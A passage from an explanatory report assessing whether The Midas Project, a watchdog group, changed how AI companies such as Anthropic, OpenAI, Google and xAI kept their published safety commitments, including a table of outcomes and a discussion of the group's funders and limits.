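A small group also has fewer people to catch its mistakes. Gallagher wrote that xAI's finished policy came six months after "its self-imposed deadline". It was about three months late by that deadline and six months late by the one in the Seoul pledge. The error doesn't affect her main argument, but it makes xAI look worse, and the group's main contribution is careful attention to dates and wording.

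The people behind the work have similar views about AI. Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute's panel included prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. The same applies to The Midas Project, given Johnston's time at PauseAI and Tallinn's fears about AI. Woodhouse's first video for the group was about the risk of extinction. He invited questions and warned that his answers "may be bleak". A commenter suspected that such warnings mostly gave AI companies the publicity they wanted before going public.

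Anyone with both copies of Anthropic's website could check whether the company deleted a line, regardless of the beliefs The Midas Project shares with its funders. Those beliefs can influence which pages the group watches, which changes it considers serious and how strictly it grades. The group has reported some findings outside its funders' main interests, such as Google's removal of language about diversity.

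### Whether companies changed their conduct

The table sorts the main cases by what happened after the group raised them, because a company's response is easier to observe than the reason for it.

| Result | Case | What the company did afterwards | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored or clarified | Anthropic's White House commitments | Promised a fix and restored the pledge by August 2025 | Anthropic might have noticed the gap itself |
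| Restored or clarified | xAI's overdue safety policy | Published it in August 2025 | The Seoul pledge and criticism of Grok 4 |
| Disputed | OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Denied a violation and promised clearer wording | OpenAI had admitted the ambiguity in its system card |
| Disputed | Google's tests of Deep Think | Said it had run additional evaluations | Google may have run them anyway |
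| Disputed | xAI's honesty threshold | Said it did not cover a coding model | Pressure to release products quickly |
| No visible response | Google's diversity wording | Gave no reply before the news appeared | Court decisions and executive orders |
| No visible response | The seven questions to OpenAI | Settled several of them through its new structure | Negotiations with two attorneys general |
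| No visible response | Anthropic's pledge to pause | Has not restored it | Competition from other developers |

Anthropic's restored pledge is the best evidence of the group's influence, because Clark promised the fix in reply to the group's posts. The evidence that the group influenced xAI's policy is much weaker.

The group also obtained some information by asking for it. Google did not disclose that it had run additional evaluations of Deep Think until the group questioned its first answer. The disclosure made Google's conduct slightly easier to judge, but it doesn't show that the company tested the model any differently as a result.

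These successes required very little of the companies. Anthropic could restore an item on a list in minutes, and Google could describe tests it had already done. Keeping the pledge to pause could have set Anthropic back months and lost it a large share of its market, and the group had no visible effect on that pledge. In July 2026, when The Midas Project had been watching the industry for about two years, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found a similar retreat at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

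That doesn't prove the group failed, since the companies might have retreated sooner or further without outside scrutiny. But there is no good comparison to test this, because the group and other critics were watching all the leading developers. The differences researchers have found between companies are also hard to attribute to a watchdog. In Wang and colleagues' study, companies that scored high on the White House commitments tended to be early signers and members of an industry safety body. They may have done more because they were closer to the problem or had more staff to work on it.

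The explanations for the retreat also suggest that publicity alone can't do much to make companies keep promises that hurt their business. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes companies steadily weakening their commitments as the potential profits grow, which fits Gallagher's argument about competition. If that is right, a watchdog would have to make breaking a promise hurt a company more than delaying a model would, and bad press from a small nonprofit rarely does that much damage. A regulator or a court might, which gives the group a reason to take its evidence to them.

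Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, claims that its index is already influencing discussions inside the companies. He told Axios that more than half of them had answered its latest survey, though they had shown almost no interest at first. He has an obvious stake in the claim, and answering a survey is much easier than keeping a promise to pause. Still, outsiders can check a rising response rate, and The Midas Project has no comparable measure of whether companies take it more seriously.

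In his 2024 appeal on Manifund, Johnston wrote that he might rather shut the group down than keep it small indefinitely. The group has since become far better known, but its clearest success at an AI company is still the restoration of an item on Anthropic's website. That did not change the company's governance or its tests, the two things Johnston most wanted to improve.
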